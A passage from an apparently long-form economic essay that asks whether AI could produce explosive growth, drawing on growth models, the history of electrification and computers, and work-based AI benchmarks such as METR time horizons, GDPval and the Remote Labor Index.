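Any number of people can use the same idea at once, unlike a truck. In a 2023 debate published by Asterisk, Besiroglu explained why this makes output more than double when a country doubles its workers and capital. The country can build a second copy of every factory, which alone doubles output. It also has twice as many researchers, and both sets of factories can use what the researchers discover. For much of history, the extra output fed more people, who had more ideas, and growth sped up. Open Philanthropy's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth* dates the end of this loop to around 1880, when people began having fewer children as they grew richer. AI would restart the loop if rising output could again pay for more researchers.

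Economists often describe research with an equation like this one, in which *A* is the level of technology and *R* is research effort:

new ideas per year = *R*^λ × *A*^(1 − β)

Here λ measures how much extra effort helps, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out. Dividing by *A* gives the growth rate of technology, *R*^λ / *A*^β. If the number of researchers stays the same, growth slows as *A* rises. If the number grows, each 1 percent of growth in research effort eventually produces λ/β percent of growth in technology, where λ/β is the return to research.

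If AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, and better algorithms increase its research effort in proportion to *A*, the growth rate becomes *A*^(λ − β). If λ is 1 and β is 0.5, each doubling of technology raises the growth rate by 41 percent. If β is 2 instead, each doubling halves it. Growth slows toward zero whenever the return to research is below 1. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that machines able to design better machines would "unquestionably" lead to an intelligence explosion. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that this doesn't follow if ideas get harder to find quickly enough.

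A growing economy can also buy more chips and laboratories, which makes acceleration easier, but inputs it can't buy more of, such as land or, for now, people, limit this effect. If those inputs earn a share θ of all income, and spending on capital and research grows in proportion to output, then output is proportional to capital^(λ/β + 1 − θ). Growth therefore accelerates if λ/β is greater than θ.

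Past growth gives a rough value for λ/β, the return to research. Tom Cunningham, in *Taking AGI Literally*, uses 5 percent a year for the growth of research labour. TFP has grown by about 1 percent a year, so λ/β is around 0.2. The table compares this value with three cases, using illustrative shares of 10 percent for land and minerals and 25 percent for physical work.

| What people still have to do | θ | Does growth accelerate at a return of 0.2? |
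|---|---|---|
| All production, while AI does the research | 0.77 | No |
| Physical work only | 0.35 | No |
| Nothing | 0.10 | Yes |

In the middle row, AI does all the mental work in the economy, including research, and growth could be very fast for some years but still slows eventually. If physical work is hard to replace, its share of income also rises as everything else gets cheaper, which makes acceleration even harder. Even AEI's *Transformative growth with AI is likely explosive growth is science fiction* quotes Charles Jones on the case in the bottom row, saying that if capital replaces all labour in making both goods and ideas, there are increasing returns to the inputs an economy can accumulate.

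Samuel Hammond reviewed this kind of work in the Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* and found it useful as a thought experiment but limited as a method. That seems fair, because a return to research measured while research labour grew by 5 percent a year is weak evidence for what would happen if it grew by 100 percent.

### How much automation explosive growth needs

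*GATE* (2025), a simulation by the research institute Epoch AI, models investment, AI progress and the wider economy together. Investment funds chip purchases and research into better chips and algorithms. The computing power used to train AI determines which tasks it can do, and the computing power left to run it determines how many digital workers there are. Those workers, people and ordinary capital produce output, part of which goes back into AI. A hypothetical planner sets investment to maximize the value people get from consumption over time.

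In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) were surprised by how little automation the GATE simulation needed to produce rapid growth. Growth could pass 20 percent a year once AI could do 30 percent of tasks, and 30 percent a year once it could do somewhere between 50 and 70 percent. GATE's default setting amounts to an elasticity of substitution between tasks of about 0.6, but they report that much lower values usually didn't prevent large accelerations. They then combined three pessimistic assumptions: developers captured only part of the value of their research, investors thought there was an even chance that AI would never get beyond 30 percent of tasks, and workers who lost their tasks never found others. Growth was still 12 percent a year when AI could do 40 percent of tasks, and it became explosive near full automation.

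These rates depend on enormous spending. GATE's planner invests $25 trillion in AI in 2025, about a quarter of world output, while the largest commitment Potlogea and Ho mention for comparison is $500 billion for OpenAI's Stargate project. With the planner's level of investment, the economy grows by 23 percent in 2027 in the default simulation, a result they call extremely unlikely. They take the investment gap as some evidence that the world spends too little on AI. They also admit that GATE may be wrong in ways investors can see, which seems the likelier explanation for most of the fiftyfold gap.

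GATE makes no distinction between manual and mental tasks. Given enough computing power, AI in the model learns plumbing just as it learns tax law, without any advance in robotics. GATE therefore can't show whether skill at answering questions would be enough for rapid growth. It also leaves out the slow spread of technology among firms, which would lower its figures, and all productivity growth from outside AI, which would raise them.

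Erdil and Besiroglu reached a more cautious conclusion with simpler models. According to Epoch AI, they see about even odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by the end of the century. They take the possibility seriously for two main reasons. AI workers would bring the increasing returns that come with more researchers, and even without those returns, the number of AI workers might grow fast enough to make the whole economy grow explosively.

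Besiroglu's estimates in the Asterisk debate fit this. He thought AI able to match people across their tasks was about 80 percent likely to arrive this century and, if it arrived, 65 percent likely to lead to explosive growth, which implies a 52 percent chance of both. His opponent, the economist Matt Clancy, thought such AI was only 10 to 20 percent likely to lead to explosive growth. Both defined explosive growth as ten times the historical rate, which Clancy took to be about 20 percent a year per person, half the rate in the claim.

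In Clancy's model, researchers must complete many different tasks to invent something, and they can't skip any. If machines take over half the tasks and the displaced researchers retrain, each remaining task gets twice as many people and the pace of invention doubles, but only once. If machines instead take over 1 percent of the tasks each year, while every task needs 1 percent more work to keep up the same pace of invention, the two effects cancel out and growth stays at 2 percent. Clancy thought this was roughly what happened in the twentieth century. Jones and Tonetti have since estimated that machines' productivity at particular tasks has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than workers', yet overall growth didn't take off.

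Explosive growth in Clancy's model requires either much faster automation or the automation of every task. If discoveries get harder as more are made, rather than as time passes, his numbers imply that 40 percent growth would require machines to take over about 15 percent of the remaining human tasks every year.

Besiroglu replied that this pace is possible. Earlier machines each did one narrow job, and firms had to reorganise around them, whereas an AI trained with more computing power improves at many tasks at once. He argued that output could rise ten- to a hundredfold even if people still had to do a quarter of all tasks. The task model supports the lower end of that range. At an elasticity of 0.5, with free movement of workers, making three quarters of the economy's tasks free multiplies output by 16. That is growth of 32 percent a year if spread over ten years, or just under 10 percent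 a year over thirty. Besiroglu expected at most a few decades between having enough computing power for the first 20 percent of tasks and having enough for 90 percent, which is compatible with either growth rate.

Clancy put physical work first on his list of "a billion little bottlenecks". Most tasks require somebody to do something in the physical world, and he didn't take it for granted that robots would be able to do them. An AI with a body might also have to learn some jobs as slowly as a human apprentice, because nobody has written down what they involve. Besiroglu agreed that such tasks might be hard, but he expected high prices in manufacturing and construction to attract investors who would pay to automate them. Clancy replied that rising wages have given firms that incentive for a century, and growth didn't speed up. He is right about the record, but it predates any technology that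 could do most of the research needed to automate the next task. The two still disagreed by about 50 percentage points, even though both were discussing AI far more capable than one that passes exams.

### How much of the dispute is about the word AGI

In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (September 2026), the economists Moll and Imas say they think an explosion in AI capabilities has already begun, but that growth above 10 percent a year is "extremely unlikely" in the next 10 to 15 years. They suggest 4 to 5 percent as a more reasonable baseline, though they don't call it a forecast. Moll has bet $40,000 on a similar view in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026).

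A good way to find out what one believes about future growth is to estimate how rich a country will be and only then work out the growth rate, although finding the resulting number incredible isn't evidence against it. An economy that doubles in 15 years grows by 4.7 percent a year, while one that grows by 40 percent a year becomes 156 times as large in the same period.

Moll and Imas agree that an ordinary undergraduate growth model, with a few innocent-looking numbers, can produce explosive growth from automation. Their objection is that it makes five assumptions and needs all of them:

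- AI automates work quickly across the whole economy.
- People go on spending heavily on the things AI makes.
- Firms invest, and somebody can afford to buy the output.
- AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy much of the value.
- AI automates research, so technology improves explosively.

The five conditions are easier to meet than they sound, because some come together. An AI that could automate the whole economy could presumably also do research. Growth of 40 percent doesn't strictly require the last condition, since *The AI Industrial Explosion* comes close to that rate with fixed technology. The first two conditions matter most. The second draws on *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, in which Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019) expected that whatever is essential but hard to improve would hold back growth. Moll and Imas include messy jobs, scarce physical inputs and services that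 people want from other people among these constraints.

A model from Anthropic, an AI company, gives some idea of how much the remaining unautomated work matters. *What will our economic future look like?* lets readers explore scenarios for the American economy, and Financial Express' *$44 trillion US economy by 2030?* describes the most extreme of them. In that scenario, AI improves itself repeatedly, spreads rapidly among firms and does nearly all knowledge work without supervision by 2030. Nurses, in the model's own example, still provide physical care. Growth reaches 15 percent a year, less than half of the 40 percent in the claim. Anthropic doesn't present this as a prediction, but a company that sells AI has little reason to understate its most extreme case.

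Cunningham's argument about bottlenecks is a reply to positions like this one. In *Taking AGI Literally*, which he labels a draft, he defines AGI as able to do every task any person can do, including physical tasks through a robot, so an economy that still needs human nurses doesn't have it. He imagines 100 million AI workers, about one for each advanced chip he expects to exist by 2030, and assumes their number doubles every year. He writes that doubling the workforce every year would by itself raise GDP by a third each year. With labour earning two thirds of income, the formula gives 59 percent, so his figure understates the growth he is arguing for.

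He also replies to the objection that firms would take decades to adopt such a system. In his example, output closes only 3.5 percent of the gap to its potential each year, a rate at which closing half of a fixed gap would take twenty years. But because the potential doubles every year, 3.5 percent of the gap soon becomes a large amount. Output grows by 3.5 percent in the first year and 56 percent in the fifth, by which time it is almost three times its starting level.

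But this depends on measuring the gap in dollars. If output instead closes 3.5 percent of the proportional (logarithmic) gap, it grows by 12 percent in the fifth year and is only 1.4 times its starting level. Under the dollar rule, the further behind a firm is, the faster it grows relative to its own size, which is hard to believe of a hospital or a building company. Slow adoption could therefore hold growth below 40 percent for longer than Cunningham allows, even with AI that meets his definition.

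Cunningham's dispute with Moll and Imas is mostly about definitions. They are forecasting the next 10 to 15 years, when they expect some work to remain beyond AI's reach, while he is describing what would happen if AI could do all work, so they could both be right. Cunningham thinks that Jones and Tonetti, and Gans and Goldfarb, expect modest growth only because they expect AGI, as he defines it, to be decades away. *The case for—and against—rapid AI-driven growth*, published by Understanding AI in January 2024, reported a similar pattern based on conversations with experts on both sides. They disagreed less than expected about the effects of human-level AI and more about when it would arrive. The model behind one forecast of 30 percent growth required robots that could fix a leaking toilet and look after toddlers.

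AGI as Cunningham defines it could dribble a basketball, because people can. The first part of the claim would then be false by definition, and by his arithmetic the second part would soon be false too. Both parts are true if AGI means the question-answering system that Cowen recognised as AGI in April 2025.

Even with a better definition, people might pay extra for human teachers and therapists whatever machines could do. Cunningham answers that the output of everything else would still double every year, and that for two centuries people have mostly chosen the machine-made version. It is also unclear how much of the change GDP would record. Trammell (2025), in *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth*, thinks we can predict little about GDP growth from economic theory alone, even under full automation. Statisticians weight each product's growth by its share of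 spending, so if people keep moving their money to new products that firms haven't yet learned to make cheaply, measured growth can stay moderate while life changes a great deal.

### Whether AI is already speeding up AI research

Much of AI research consists of writing and testing software, which requires no physical work. If one of the loops has started, it is probably this one. The evidence comes mostly from the companies that sell the models, and Cunningham and colleagues collected the main figures. Anthropic reported that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Its staff estimated that Claude made them roughly four times as productive. Anthropic also compared its models with human researchers on decisions about AI research. Mythos Preview did better than the researchers 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent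 for the Claude models of 2025. OpenAI said that the share of its research computing devoted to AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.

Each figure has a problem. Lines of code are easy to produce in bulk, and twice as many lines needn't contain twice as many ideas. People are poor judges of how much time a tool saves them, and technical workers surveyed by METR gave estimates of only 1.4 to 2 times. A share that grew a hundredfold must have started below 1 percent, and it measures OpenAI's spending on AI researchers rather than their discoveries. No laboratory has published how its research budget divides between people, experiments and AI coding, so outsiders can't convert these figures into a rate of progress.

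Cunningham and colleagues still attempted a rough calculation, measuring AI by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Across past models, raising the score by one point took about 15 percent more computing power, or algorithms about 15 percent more efficient. They assumed that the efficiency of algorithms grows in proportion to research effort (a return to research of 1), because both had been roughly tripling every year. For the loop to keep accelerating without more people or chips, a model one point better must therefore make research at least 15 percent more productive.

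Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. If Anthropic's fourfold estimate is right, and Claude gave no net help at the start, productivity rose by about 9 percent per point. The loop would have needed productivity to rise roughly tenfold. METR's survey figures would give only 2 to 4 percent per point. Research also needs computing power for experiments, so making programmers four times as productive makes research as a whole less than four times as productive.

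The answer is sensitive to the rate of algorithmic progress, though, and the paper lists estimates from threefold to tenfold a year. At tenfold, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to around 7 percent per point, which Anthropic's estimate would exceed and METR's would not. OpenAI's surge in spending on AI coding points to a higher threshold, because a laboratory that puts in much more effort for the same progress has a lower return. The 9 percent is also an average over a period in which AI was becoming more useful to researchers. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is probably not sustaining itself yet, but they don't rule out that it soon will.

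The acceleration could also start and then stall. If half the computing in a training run goes to a step that AI can improve without limit, and half to a step it can't improve at all, the run can become at most twice as efficient. Experiments could be another limit, because they need chips however capable the researcher is. In 2024, only about a tenth of OpenAI's computing for research and development went to final training runs, and most of the rest went to experiments.

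The paper also distinguishes narrow abilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which raise output in the rest of the economy. AI can practise most easily where a computer can check the answer, as in programming and much of mathematics. A feedback loop built on such tasks could make scores on tests with answer keys rise faster every year, but economic growth might not follow if AI remained mediocre at work that nobody can grade automatically.

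Physical work becomes necessary again when the researchers need more chips and electricity than they have. Someone has to get permission for the data centres and build them. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition ended at least 20 data centre projects in the United States.

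## How long earlier technologies took to raise output

Building power stations was slow a century ago too, and American factories took years to gain much from electricity even after it reached them. The economic historian Paul David (1990) imagined an observer in 1900 who saw electric dynamos "everywhere but in the productivity statistics". Electric motors then supplied less than 5 percent of the power that drove factory machines, and their share took about two more decades to reach half.

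### Electric motors in factories

In a factory of the early 1880s, a single steam engine or water wheel usually turned long metal shafts under the ceilings, and leather belts carried the motion down to the machines. Devine (1982), in *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing*, describes the drawbacks of this arrangement. Machines had to stand in rows along the shafts, regardless of the order of the work. All the shafts turned all day, even if only one machine was running, and a breakdown could stop the whole factory.

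American manufacturers probably began using electric motors in 1883. At first they simply swapped the steam engine for a large motor and kept the shafts and belts. In the 1890s some firms divided their machines into groups and gave each group its own motor and a short shaft. The last step was to put a motor on every machine and take the shafts out, which became the usual practice only in the 1920s. Devine's figures show how productivity in manufacturing changed as motors spread:

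| Year | Electric share of factory power | Output per hour worked (1879 = 100) | Output per unit of capital (1879 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1889 | under 1% | 127 | 78 |
| 1899 | 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | 25% | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | 53% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | 78% | 322 | 75 |

Between 1899 and 1919 the electric share rose tenfold, yet output per hour grew by only 1.2 percent a year. Output per hour then grew by 5.6 percent a year in the 1920s.

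Cheaper power can't explain the jump. Power for the machines was probably about 5 percent of production costs, so by Hulten's rule even free power would have raised output by only about 5 percent. Yet engineers who put a motor on each machine reported getting 20 to 30 percent more output from the same floor space, machines and workers. They could arrange machines in the order of the work. With no belts overhead, they could install cranes and better lighting, and machines ran at a steadier speed. Some of these engineers worked for companies that sold motors, so their figures may be too high. Still, Acemoglu's estimate for AI uses the same rule, so it could miss a similar gain from reorganising offices.

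Firms had sensible reasons to delay giving each machine its own electric motor. It meant buying five to seven times as much motor capacity as a shared motor required. Toolmakers still built most machines to be driven by belts, and in 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had adapted only 30 percent of their range to motors. David and Wright's *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (1999) attributes most of the delay to old factories that still worked too well to be worth replacing. Electricity from regional power companies did not become much cheaper until after about 1914.

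David and Wright found that when the gains came, productivity growth sped up in 13 of 14 groups of manufacturing industries. TFP in manufacturing had grown by less than 1 percent a year for three decades, then rose by 76 percent over the 1920s. Across the whole private economy, TFP rose by 22 percent that decade, or about 2 percent a year. As calculated earlier, an economy growing at 40 percent a year would need TFP to grow by about 25 percent a year, far faster than it did in the 1920s.

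Electricity was only part of the reason productivity grew faster in American factories. War and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and by the early 1920s an hour of factory labour cost 50 to 70 percent more, relative to other prices, than a decade before. Employers became choosier and tried to keep their workers longer, and investment in new plant was high. British factories electrified too, but their TFP grew much more slowly, by 1.9 percent a year between 1924 and 1937.

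### Computers from 1987 to 2004

David adapted his line about dynamos from Robert Solow, a Nobel laureate in economics, who wrote in July 1987, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Measured productivity growth had indeed slowed. *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (David, 2000) reports that output per hour in American business grew by about 3.1 percent a year from 1950 to 1972 and 1.3 percent from 1972 to 1988. From 1988 to 1996, as computers reached most desks, it grew by 0.8 percent a year.

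Computers added little to economic growth at first, partly because they were still a small part of the economy. David cites Daniel Sichel's estimate for 1987 to 1993, in which income from hardware made up about 0.9 percent of national income and income from software 0.7 percent. The amount of hardware in use grew by 17 percent a year and software by 15 percent. Multiplying each share by its growth rate and adding the results gives only about a quarter of a percentage point of yearly growth.

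David thought the way firms used computers also mattered. Over its life, a personal computer could cost a business ten times its purchase price, much of it for support and the time people spent learning to use it. Many firms used their PCs mostly to imitate the simple terminals they had replaced, connected to the same central computer. Letters looked better, but the way groups worked together hardly changed. Factory owners had similarly bought motors but kept the shafts.

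American productivity then recovered, and from 1995 to 2004 output per hour grew by nearly 3 percent a year. The White House's Council of Economic Advisers, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), traces much of the 1990s gain to investments firms made in the 1970s and 1980s. But the surge ended while computers were still improving rapidly. Syverson (2022), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, reports that productivity growth slowed after 2004 in 27 of 32 rich countries. The Council cites an estimate that the whole information technology revolution had raised American GDP by about 14 percent, which an economy growing at 40 percent a year would add in less than five months.

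### The productivity J-curve

Official statistics also understate productivity in the early years of a new technology. Suppose a firm with sales of $100 million takes a tenth of its staff off their usual jobs for a year to redesign how it works. Sales fall to $90 million, and because the hours and equipment haven't changed, statisticians record a 10 percent fall in productivity. But the firm has also produced a better way of working. If that is worth $10 million and statisticians counted it, they would record no change in productivity.

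The next year the staff return to their jobs, and the new methods raise sales to $104 million. Measured productivity jumps by almost 16 percent. This overstates the real gain, because the starting figure was too low and part of the extra output is the return on an investment that nobody recorded. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, named the pattern after the shape of the error over time, which dips below zero and then rises above it. In their model the error disappears once this hidden investment settles into a steady pattern, even if firms keep making it.

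Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate hidden investment from share prices. If investors value a company at far more than its recorded assets would cost to replace, the difference may reflect trained staff and good procedures that its accounts leave out. After adjusting for the hidden investment that accompanies research, software and computer hardware, they found that American total factor productivity (TFP) was 11.3 percent above the official level at the end of 2004 and 15.9 percent above it at the end of 2017. True TFP therefore grew about 0.3 percentage points a year faster than the official figure over that period. The slowdown in American productivity was several times larger than this difference, so most of it was real. They found that the effect of AI was small but growing.

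The method assumes that investors value firms correctly, so if they overpay for technology shares, it counts the excess as hidden capital. The initial dip in the J-curve also doesn't show whether a technology will pay off, because a firm that reorganises around a useless tool loses output at first too.

### What happened to farming

Farming shows what can happen when machines take over almost all the work in an industry. In 1900 about four in ten American workers farmed. Fewer than two in a hundred do now, though the country has more than four times as many people to feed. Farming accounts for only about 1 percent of GDP. Food became cheap, and since people can eat only so much, they spent the savings on other things, which is another case of Baumol's effect. If the remaining farm work became free tomorrow, the gain would be about 1 percent of output by Hulten's rule.

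That small share leaves out most of the benefit, which is everything that the people who left farming, and their descendants, have produced since. But the move out of farming took generations, and the American economy kept growing at about 3 percent a year throughout. Routine mental work could follow the same pattern, with AI doing most of the world's bookkeeping at almost no cost. The comparison fits research less well, because people can always use another cure or a better battery.

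### The fastest growth on record

No large economy has ever grown by 40 percent in a year. America's best year since official annual figures began in 1929 was 1942, when war orders filled factories that the Depression had left idle and the economy grew by about 19 percent. China's best year since its market reforms began in 1978 was 1984, at about 15 percent. Its growth then averaged near 10 percent a year for three decades, which multiplies output about seventeen times. Growth of 40 percent a year would achieve the same increase in eight and a half years. China was also catching up with richer countries. It could copy machines and methods they had already developed, and hundreds of millions of people could leave low-paid farm work for factories.

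The few countries whose economies have grown more than 40 percent in a year were mostly small ones that had struck oil, or ones recovering from a war. Guyana, with about 800,000 people, began pumping oil from an offshore field in December 2019. Its real GDP grew by more than 40 percent in 2020 and by about 60 percent in 2022. Before the oil, Guyana's economy produced about $5 billion a year, so 40 percent growth meant adding $2 billion, which a single oil project can supply. Foreign companies brought the ships, engineers and money, and other countries bought the oil.

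The United States would have to add $12 trillion in output in the first year. No other economy is big enough to supply the equipment or buy the extra output, and the growth would have to come from thousands of industries at once. Rebounds after wars are no better a guide, because a recovering country is mostly putting existing workers and equipment back to use.

This record is good evidence against 40 percent growth from any technology that leaves people doing much of the work. It is weaker evidence about machines that could replace all labour, since no country has ever had them. Similarly, someone in 1700 who looked only at past growth would have ruled out the Industrial Revolution.

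The Council of Economic Advisers lists two estimates of AI's effect on GDP that reach 45 percent, but one is a total gain over ten years and the other is growth per year. The yearly estimate is by the economist Robin Hanson, who assumes that AI can do every human task.

### Whether AI could spread faster than motors and computers

There are good reasons to expect AI to spread faster than electricity did. In late 1886, four years after Thomas Edison began selling electric power, about 250 of the first reliable motors above one horsepower were running in American cities. ChatGPT isn't yet four years old, and anyone with a phone can use it. Firms can also install a chatbot without replacing their buildings, and old buildings caused much of the delay that David and Wright describe.

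Latecomers can also skip steps. British factories had poor access to cheap electricity until the late 1920s, but by the end of the 1930s they used electric power about as widely as American ones. Once a few companies have worked out how to organise an office around AI, others can copy them.

Firms often didn't gain from electric motors without expert help, so in 1905 the Detroit Edison Company lent motors to manufacturers and sent engineers to fit them for free. Unlike a motor, an AI system that writes software may do part of its own installation, because it can connect itself to a company's records and draft the new instructions for staff.

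Messer (2026), in *AI is everywhere except in the GDP numbers*, predicts that AI will take five to eight years to show up in productivity, compared with fifteen for computers. He runs a company that sells AI to businesses, and he says his customers see improvements within weeks. Improvements at selected customers are weak evidence about a whole economy, but his estimate could still be right.

Electricity and personal computers were both adopted quickly, but neither raised output quickly. By 1919, American factories got more than half their power from electricity, yet their output per hour was growing barely faster than before. Personal computers were slow to bring gains even though they didn't require new buildings. A company that gives every employee a chatbot and changes nothing else may be like an early electrified factory that used one large motor to turn its old shafts.

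Reorganising is slow partly because it depends on people outside the firm. David expected a technology of this kind to need new skills, regulations and forms of legal property, and thought such changes usually take decades. Faster software does little to speed up decisions about regulation and liability. For example, a hospital can buy a diagnostic system quickly, but it can't let the system treat patients alone until regulators allow it and somebody agrees to be liable for its mistakes.

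The history of electrification does not show when AI would cause a surge in output. David and Wright warned against drawing this kind of inference about computers in 1999. They thought the history could show that it was too early to be disappointed in computers, but not that a surge had to come.

A shorter delay would also not make the eventual gain larger. Suppose AI brought the whole TFP gain of the 1920s, 22 percent, in two years instead of ten. TFP would grow by about 10 percent a year, faster than in any normal period on record, but only for those two years. To keep output growing at 40 percent a year, the economy would need a gain of that size roughly every eleven months.

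## Tests that use paid work instead of exam questions

Delays like these matter only if the machine can do the work once a firm installs it, and an exam score is weak evidence that it can. The best-known case is the bar exam, which most American lawyers must pass before they can practise and which GPT-4 passed in 2023. Second Thoughts' *Toward Better AI Milestones*, a blog post from that year, pointed out that the model still lacked memory, reliable extended reasoning and the habit of sticking to known facts, all of which a practising lawyer needs. Similarly, people decades earlier had thought chess required general reasoning, until programmers found that searching through possible moves, with some rules for judging positions, was enough.

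Exams are a better test of people than of language models. A graduate who can answer hard legal questions can nearly always remember what a client said last week, so nobody tests for that, but a language model can have the first ability without the second.

A lawyer's work is less self-contained than an exam question, and she faces consequences if she misses a deadline. Nobody can sue a model or take away its licence, so someone else has to take responsibility for its errors and will want to check its work first.

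### What 99 percent per step adds up to

Under the O-ring model, an AI that gets each step right 99 percent of the time finishes a 100-step job correctly only about 37 percent of the time (0.99^100). To finish 90 percent of jobs correctly, it would need to get each step right 99.9 percent of the time. These two levels of reliability are hard to tell apart on an exam. On the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, an AI with 99 percent accuracy would get about two wrong, and one with 99.9 percent accuracy would usually get none wrong.

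The calculation doesn't hold if the AI can detect and fix its errors. If it fixes nine in ten, only one step in a thousand stays wrong, and about 90 percent of jobs succeed. So a system's ability to check its own work can matter more than a small difference in how often it errs. The calculation also doesn't hold when errors cluster. A system that misreads the client's instructions in 1 percent of jobs, and gets every step of those jobs wrong, has a 99 percent success rate per step and completes 99 percent of its jobs. Many errors are also harmless, like a typo in a first draft.

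### How long a task AI can finish

An AI that gets each step right 99 percent of the time and never corrects its mistakes would complete half of its jobs if they were 69 steps long, and 80 percent if they were 22 steps long. METR also relates success to task length, but measures length by how long skilled people take. It times them on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then has each model try the same tasks and fits a curve to show how the model's success rate falls as the human time rises. The 50 percent time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50 percent, though the model itself may need only a few minutes.

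The 80 percent horizon is always shorter than the 50 percent horizon, often by a lot. Suppose a model has a 50 percent horizon of four hours, so its odds of success on a four-hour task are 1 to 1, and the odds double each time the task length halves. Its odds are then 2 to 1 at two hours and 4 to 1 at one hour. Odds of 4 to 1 are an 80 percent success rate, so its 80 percent horizon is one hour. An employer who needed 99 percent reliability would have to limit it to tasks of about two and a half minutes.

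METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the 50 percent horizon at 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months later. In March METR corrected its method, which lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20 percent. By May it gave only a lower bound of "at least 16 hours" for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, and it warned that its tasks couldn't reliably measure longer horizons.

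METR estimates the task length at which a model's success rate falls to half, so it needs tasks that the model often fails. When a model succeeds at nearly all of the tasks, the estimate depends on a few very long ones, and one lucky result can change it by hours. Longer tasks would help, but as Second Thoughts noted, timing a person on a one-month task takes a month of work for each data point.

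### Office tasks judged by experts

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers more of the economy than METR's tasks, which cover a narrow part of it. It includes 44 occupations from the nine sectors that each produce over 5 percent of American GDP. They have the highest total wages among occupations in those sectors that people do mostly on a computer. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on the kind of work they do. Each task has a request, often with files attached, and a finished product such as a spreadsheet or a slide deck. A task takes an expert about seven hours on average.

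The main scores come from 220 of these tasks. Other experts from the same occupation compare the model's work with the human's without being told which is which. Each comparison takes over an hour. A model's score is the share of comparisons it wins or ties. In the first results, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 did best, at 47.6 percent, and OpenAI's own GPT-5 had a win rate of 39 percent. OpenAI later reported 70.9 percent for GPT-5.2, released in December 2025.

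Even a score of 100 percent wouldn't mean a model could take over these jobs. Patwardhan and colleagues left out tasks that depend on proprietary software, private personal data or conversations with other people, and they wrote out the full context for the rest. When they cut the instructions to 42 percent of their usual length, omitting details such as where to find a figure in the attached files, GPT-5 did worse and had trouble working out the context. The experts' judgments also depend partly on taste, and two experts agreed only 71 percent of the time. Much of Claude's lead came from layout and formatting, while GPT-5 was better at following instructions and calculating correctly.

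GPT-5 could find some of its errors when told to look. When a new prompt had it check its work, the share of runs in which it inspected its own files as images rose from 15 to 97 percent, and its win rate rose by 5 percentage points.

Patwardhan and colleagues also estimated what checking by a person costs. An expert needs 404 minutes on average to do one of the 220 tasks and GPT-5 needs about four and a half, so the model looks 90 times faster. But the expert then spends 109 minutes judging the result, and has to do the task anyway if the result isn't good enough:

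expected time = model's time + checking time + (1 − win rate) × expert's time

At a win rate of 39 percent, the total time is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes, which is 11 percent less than the 404 minutes the expert would take alone. GPT-4o won only 12.5 percent of comparisons, so the expert would have been quicker without it.

On these figures, AI saves time only when its win rate is above about 28 percent. Matching Acemoglu's 27 percent time saving would require a win rate of 55 percent, which GPT-5.2 exceeds. Even a perfect model would save only 72 percent of the expert's time if the expert still spent 109 minutes on every check. Saving more than that would require people to trust the model enough to check less.

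The formula underrates AI in some ways, because experts get quicker at checking with practice and firms check people's work too. But it leaves out the harm from catastrophic errors. When other experts reviewed the comparisons GPT-5 had lost, they most often judged its work acceptable but worse than the human's. They judged about 3 percent of the losses catastrophic, a category for things like a wrong diagnosis or an insulted customer. That is roughly one task in 55, so an employee who took seven hours per task and made catastrophic errors at that rate would make one about every ten weeks.

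### Freelance projects from start to finish

A freelance client pays for a finished product and can refuse a bad one. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses 240 completed projects, most of them from freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork. The work includes architecture, animation, product design, audio and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200.

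An AI agent, a model that can run software and work through many steps by itself, receives the client's brief and files. Three people compare the agent's work with the professional's and vote on whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as equally good. The evaluators agreed with one another 94 percent of the time. The agent's score, called the automation rate, is the share of projects that pass.

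In the first results, from October 2025, the best agent, Manus, completed only 2.5 percent of the projects. Those six projects were worth $1,720 out of a possible $143,991, so they were mostly cheap ones. GPT-5 completed four. Evaluators found 46 percent of all the agents' work to be of poor quality, 36 percent incomplete and 18 percent corrupted. Some agents delivered an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes, or drew a house that looked different in each view. Many failures happened because the agents couldn't check and fix their work, especially when that meant looking closely at a building or playing a game.

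Scores have risen quickly since. In July 2026 Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, and The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reported a new record of 16.1 percent. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* now gives these figures:

| Model | Automation rate | Projects completed (of 240) |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 4.2% | 10 |
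| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 6.3% | 15 |
| Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 8.3% | 20 |
| Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 15.8% | 38 |

With only 240 projects, Fable 5's score could easily have fallen anywhere between 11 and 21 percent by chance, but chance can't explain a rise from six projects to 38. Better working conditions explain some of the rise. Agents now get up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional programs, and a graphics processor when they need one. A second agent also inspects each product as a demanding client would and sends it back for revision. The Center reports that this review helps because agents tend to be too optimistic about their own work, but it doesn't say how much.

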